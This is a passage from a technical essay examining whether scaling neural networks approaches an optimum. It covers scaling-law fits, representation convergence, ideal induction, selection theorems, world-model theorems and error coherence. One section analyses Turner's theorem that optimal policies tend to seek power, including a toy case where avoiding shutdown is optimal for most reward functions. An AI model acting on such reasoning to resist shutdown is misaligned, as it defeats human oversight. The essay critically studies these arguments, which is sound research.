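|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
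| 10 | 2.501 | 2.501 |
| 100 | 2.251 | 2.051 |
| Floor of the fitted curve | 2.0 | −2.1 |

The last row comes from fitting D + C × c^(−β), the form Vyas and colleagues used for width, exactly through the three points. With a single recipe, the fit recovers the true floor. With the switch, the three points still look like an ordinary series of improving models, but the fitted floor is −2.1. No recipe approaches that loss, and cross-entropy is never negative.

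More data points would make the mistake easier to notice, but a good fit across recipes would not make the fitted floor a limit of training. It would mean that research and spending had so far improved the models at a regular rate. That rate can be useful for forecasting as long as it holds, and OpenAI's losses followed a fairly steady trend for more than three years before the break. Counting the research process as part of the rule would give a single sequence only if the rule specified which recipe comes next, and nobody knows how to write that down. Magic's four models do share a recipe, so it at least makes sense to ask what loss they would approach with unlimited computation and data.

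## What limit is assumed when people argue that larger models approach an optimum?

A sequence of models that share a recipe may approach some limiting loss, but nothing guarantees that this is the lowest loss any model could reach. Arguments about future AI systems often pass over the difference. They work out what a perfect predictor or a perfect agent would be like, and then expect larger models to become more like it. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

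1. An optimal system has property P.
2. Larger models approach the optimum.
3. So a large enough model will have property P.

P might be a shared picture of the world, a preference for simple explanations, an internal model of the environment or a tendency to acquire power. The argument is a reconstruction of a pattern that appears in several texts, usually with more qualifications.

"Optimum" can mean several different things, and a proof about one kind of optimum doesn't carry over to the others. A model with the lowest training loss may only have memorized its examples. A model with the lowest expected loss on new data has to generalize, but it doesn't have to plan or pursue anything. An agent with the highest expected reward only has to know about things that affect its reward.

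The second premise depends on the scaling path. A wider network can represent every function a narrower one can, because the output weights of its extra neurons can be zero. Widening therefore never makes the best available function worse, but training may not find that function. In the earlier parity example with 30 inputs, a network with 15 hidden neurons could compute the answer exactly. But with only a million training examples, widening a network under NTP won't bring its expected loss close to the optimum.

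Finally, a system can be very close to the optimum and still lack property P. Suppose that one decision in a million calls for action A and all the others call for B. An agent that always picks B collects 99.9999% of the available reward, so a high score is almost no evidence that an agent would ever pick A. To conclude that a model has P, we need to know that every system without P falls short of the optimum by at least some margin, and that the model falls short by less. Sometimes no such margin exists. For example, the two exact fits to one training example in an earlier section both had zero training loss but disagreed on new inputs.

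### A representation that all large models share

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one representation, which reflects the statistics of the world behind the data. They describe a representation by its kernel. One of their explanations, the "capacity hypothesis", is that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge to a shared representation.

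People who make this argument assume that a globally optimal representation exists for standard training objectives. A small model may be unable to compute it, so two small models end up with different approximations. A larger model is more likely to be able to compute it. With enough data and better optimization, larger models of different architectures should therefore tend toward the same representation.

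Huh and colleagues state these conditions openly, but their argument depends mostly on them. Their case for the capacity hypothesis does not discuss parameterization, so what follows is a reconstruction. As two networks with the same architecture but different random weights grow wider under NTP, their hidden layers approach the same fixed kernel. The two representations become identical in Huh and colleagues' sense, although neither was learned from the data. Under µP, the two networks' kernels also approach a common limit, but that limit depends on the data. Large models should therefore agree more as they grow under either parameterization, but their agreement reflects the world only under µP.

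Some evidence suggests that architecture matters in practice. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two kernels from 0 to 1. The score was 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones, so training made the models less similar. The similarity that remains after training may still be more meaningful than the similarity before it, but a high raw score does not prove that models have learned similar things.

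The condition about optimization can fail too. *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (Huh, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the Platonic hypothesis, also describes ReLU networks of different depths trained to fit linear functions. The shallow networks reached zero training loss, but deeper ones ended with a higher loss, especially when the function had a high rank, meaning that it combined the inputs in many independent ways. Huh tried a wide range of hyperparameters and attributes the result to a bias of deep networks toward low-rank functions, which are simple in that sense.

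Huh and colleagues also cite a preference for simple functions as a cause of convergence. They need it because a large model can fit the same data in many ways. In the thesis experiment, however, this preference kept the larger models away from the training optimum, which complicates the hypothesis.

There may also be many optimal representations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove this for a linear autoencoder, a network that turns its input into features with one matrix, the encoder, and reconstructs the input with another, the decoder. A version with two uncorrelated inputs, each with its own encoder weight e and decoder weight w, shows why. Reconstruction is perfect when ew = 1. Gradient flow keeps c = e² − w² at its initial value, so a network that reaches perfect reconstruction has

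e² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2

If all four weights start at 2, then c = 0 and both inputs end with e² = 1. If the first input instead starts with e = 2 and w = 1, and the second with e = 1 and w = 2, then the first ends with e² = 3.30 and the second with e² = 0.30. Both networks reconstruct every input perfectly, but in the second network, a change in the first input moves the features about 11 times as far, in squared distance, as an equal change in the second input. The two networks can therefore differ in which of several inputs they represent as most alike.

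Weight decay makes every optimal solution assign the same similarities, but more data doesn't, because c depends only on the initial weights. Shi and colleagues vary the initialization and the training procedure here, not the width, so their theorem is only a parallel to the choice of parameterization, though it is the closest formal one.

### What the re-tests found

Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing image models with language models. For each of 1,024 picture-caption pairs, they found the ten nearest pictures according to an image model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many matched. Better language models matched image models more closely, although the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Several groups re-examined this result in 2026.

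Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise similarity scores. With a fixed number of samples, the CKA score of two unrelated representations grows with their width. Depth can also raise scores, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare and researchers usually report the best match. They shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbor overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

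Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that image and language models are converging. When the collection of pictures and captions grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept an overlap of at least 0.35. The overlap between image and language models stayed stable only if the number of neighbors grew along with the collection. So these models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models against the original trend, in which better language models matched image models more closely. Recent models no longer followed it on reasoning benchmarks, although it partly continued on two measures closer to next-word prediction.

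Shi and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the choice of measure. Finding the ten nearest neighbors among millions is a finer test than finding them among a thousand, so we should expect some drop. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can reverse a trend when applied to the best-matching layers. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign.

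*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agreement on a larger scale by comparing the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. More capable models shared more of these links but agreed much less on their lengths. According to Shi and colleagues, about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the comparison mostly repeats the local measure. They consider convergence of the overall geometry an open question.

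These comparisons pool models from several developers, and the models differ in data and training recipe as well as size, so even a clean trend would not show what any one scaling path leads to.

### Ideal induction

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that no computer can carry out in full. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of K bits an initial weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. It then discards the programs that contradict the data and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. For yes-or-no questions, each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight. The program that produced the data is never discarded, so if it has K bits, the method makes at most about K mistakes.

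Some people hope that large neural networks approximate this ideal because they prefer simple functions. Vivek Hebbar, an AI alignment researcher, built a toy model in which very wide networks with the standard initialization fall far short of it. Hebbar assumes that such a network trains only its output weights, so it performs linear regression on fixed random features. This description is exact for one hidden layer when the learning rate is η/n, but in deeper networks the matrices between hidden layers also contribute to the kernel.

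In the toy model, there are d training examples with labels of +1 or −1. A small fraction p of the features match every label, and the others are coin flips. Regression that starts from zero gives each feature a weight proportional to the sum of its products with the labels. This sum is d for a perfect feature and typically about √d, with either sign, for a random one. A feature's contribution to fitting the labels is proportional to the square of this sum, so

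(contribution of perfect features) / (contribution of random features) = p d² / ((1 − p) d) ≈ p d

If one feature in a million is perfect, the perfect features account for only about 0.1% of the fit with 1,000 examples, and for half of it with a million. Hebbar then supposes that a feature with a complexity of C bits makes up a 2⁻ᶜ share of all features. The network would then need about 2ᶜ examples, which is about a million for 20 bits and a trillion for 40. Ignoring constants, Solomonoff induction would need about 20 examples in the first case and 40 in the second.

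The share 2⁻ᶜ is an assumption, and real features are neither perfect nor pure noise. The contributions of infinitely many coin-flip features to the prediction for a new input cancel, so the network's output in the first case would be 1,000 times too small but still have the right sign. Random features in a real network have structure in common and do not cancel as completely. The parity bound supports the general conclusion better because it does not rely on this simplification.

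Hebbar connects the claim to parameterization, since it is about one initialization at infinite width, and expects that a different initialization or added regularization would probably fix the problem. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem is consistent with this, since their Bayesian learner with mean-field scaling can learn parities from few examples.

In an Alignment Forum discussion of the kernel limit, one participant distinguished two claims about simplicity that are easy to confuse:

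- Likely functions are simple: any function that random weights often produce has a short description.
- Simple functions are likely: random weights often produce any function that has a short description.

The proofs support the claim that likely functions are simple, but this could be true even of a network that can learn only linear functions. Solomonoff induction's guarantee requires the converse, that simple functions are likely, because the true program must start with a weight of at least about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its length in bits. Evidence that trained networks tend to learn simple functions therefore doesn't show that they approach ideal induction. The participant suspected that some simple functions are unlikely in the kernel limit but knew of no proof.

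### Good regulators and compact search

People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) for the idea that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimizes the entropy of its environment, making the outcome as predictable as possible, must have a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The "model" is just this assignment of actions to states. By that standard, a thermostat's rule of heating when the room is cold and stopping when it is warm is a model of the room. So even if larger models came arbitrarily close to this optimum, the theorem would not show that they contain a model in any stronger sense.

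John Wentworth's proposed "selection theorems" are meant to give stronger results about the internal structure that develops when evolution or gradient descent selects for good performance. Wentworth has argued along these lines that we can probably rule out that training produces "a spread of situationally-activated computations", because an explicit search process with a simple objective would encode the same behavior more compactly.

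*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that compactness is the wrong optimum. A program's length doesn't reflect how long it takes to run. One of the shortest sorting programs, for example, shuffles the list at random until it happens to be in order. A neural network has a fixed number of operations, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss within that limit. Any operations used for search are unavailable for other computations. The post allows exceptions, such as random mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn.

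Wentworth replied that search need not mean checking millions of candidates. People solve hard problems mostly by finding subproblems and analogies, and these methods work on a wide range of tasks. Another commenter defended the role of simplicity, arguing that simple behaviors take up more of the space of possible weights, so training from a random starting point is more likely to land on them. The post's author answered that gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, which need not have a short description.

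The kind of compactness that training favors depends on the parameterization, although the exchange is not about scaling rules. In the kernel limit, the initial kernel determines which norm training keeps small, while a feature-learning network can favor solutions that use only a few inputs. So anyone who predicts search from a preference for compactness has to say which kind training favors on the path in question.

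### Optimal policies and power

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. For example, an agent might have a choice between shutting down, which leads to one final state, and staying on, which lets it choose among three others. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of all reward functions. If staying on offered 99 final states instead of three, it would be optimal for 99% of them.

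The optimum here is the highest expected reward in a known environment. The theorem doesn't involve a neural network or a training process. To apply it to large models, one has to assume that training leads to nearly optimal policies and that the reward functions developers choose are typical of the ones the theorem counts. Even then, a nearly optimal policy may not act as an optimal one would. If shutting down earns 0.95 and the best alternative earns 0.96, an agent that shuts down loses only about 1% of the reward.

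Turner later criticized the use of such results to predict what trained networks will do. The objection covers any argument that infers what a process produces from what it selects for, without explaining the mechanism. Wolves with sniper rifles would have a huge fitness advantage, but no series of mutations leads to them. Similarly, suppose a glitch in a video game gave a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions. The policy with the highest reward would use the glitch, but an agent learns only from what it has tried. Even with two options at each step, random play would find the sequence about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts.

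Turner's other objection is that the same feedback is consistent with many goals. An agent rewarded for human approval might learn to always seek approval, or to seek it in familiar situations and something else in unusual ones. If the unusual situations don't come up in training, the agent earns the same reward with either goal.

In the same discussion, another participant replied that trained agents often do well at the same task in new situations, so they will plausibly maximize something closely correlated with the reward, if not the reward itself. Turner agreed that they would earn much more reward than untrained networks but thought this was too weak to support strong predictions. Turner also criticized selection arguments for ignoring details such as the size of the network and the length of training. That criticism comes close to asking for a scaling path, although connecting it to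 parameterization is again a reconstruction.

The case for power-seeking may not need optimality. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the counting argument to many imperfect decision procedures, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them toward different outcomes. The extended argument is about most parameter settings rather than optimal policies, and it does not show which setting a particular training process will reach.

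### Arguments that need no infinite limit

People who expect larger models to get closer to an optimum have a good reply to the worry that scaling may follow the wrong path. Developers compare recipes and keep those that lower the loss, so they would probably notice and abandon a parameterization that led toward a bad kernel limit. Because this selection steers scaling toward better performance, they can expect further progress without a theorem about infinite width.

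This is a strong reply if "optimum" means the lowest value of whatever developers measure. But it doesn't identify a limit, because each new recipe changes the sequence. It also supports claims only about properties that improve the measured score. Knowledge of the world helps predict text, so selection for low loss should favor it. But if two recipes reach the same loss and only one produces property P, that selection doesn't favor either one.

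Another approach is to prove that a certain level of performance requires the property. Richens and colleagues do this for world models. Their environment has finitely many states, and each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent receives goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and a goal's depth is the number of such steps it contains.

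The theorem assumes bounded regret, where regret means how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Its choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability p, with

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this bound for p = 0.5.

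| Allowed failure rate δ | Depth 2 | Depth 101 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | No useful bound | 0.224 | 0.022 |

If an agent achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on long enough goals, it must encode accurate probabilities.

The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices between two goals. For example, suppose the agent can aim for an action to produce a given result either at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from one to the other at around k = 70, the probability of that result must be about 0.7.

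The theorem applies to any agent that meets the bound, whatever its architecture, so a network in the kernel limit that met the bound would also have to encode a world model. The theorem does not involve an infinite limit. Unlike the general argument, it specifies how far an agent can fall short of the optimum and still have to encode a world model. We have to measure whether a particular large model performs this well.

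The requirements are demanding, though. The agent must observe the whole state of the environment, the transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The bound must also hold for every goal in the family, although the proof uses only a small portion of those goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents violated this last requirement by failing some goals completely, but Richens and colleagues could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error when the agents did well on average.

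The theorem requires long goals, since Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains information about these probabilities, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Do larger models make more systematic errors?

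A common worry about advanced AI is that it will pursue the wrong goal with great competence. If larger models approach this kind of optimum, their remaining errors should become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking the same model the same question many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers vary. Here the answers come from repeated attempts by one model, while the earlier comparison of narrow and wide networks used the same terms for differences between separately trained networks. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors are all random.

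In every setting tested, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the tasks ranged from science questions to programming. The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors overall on a test of general knowledge. As size increased, errors became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

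In the most direct test of the optimizer picture, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an optimization algorithm that moves step by step toward the minimum of a quadratic function. Each network learned to predict each step from the current position, then had to find the minimum by following its own predictions. As the networks grew, they got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

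A model can approach the optimum while its errors become less systematic. Suppose that bias² and variance both start at 1, that bias² is inversely proportional to model size, and that variance is inversely proportional to the square root of model size. A model 100 times larger then has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.1. Its total error has fallen from 2 to 0.11, but variance's share of it has risen from 50% to 91%.

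The imitation experiment may exaggerate the effect. The networks learned from single correct steps, so they had no practice at recovering from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning based on the final outcome would reward them for correcting these mistakes. Averaging answers can also help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. However, an agent that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

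The study also compares model sizes rather than scaling rules, so it can't show whether another parameterization would change the balance between bias and variance, and its tasks have clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues split bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the developers intended. Only the first shrinks as the model gets better at its training objective. If the objective is wrong, they expect the second to dominate in very capable models, because the other sources of error go to zero.
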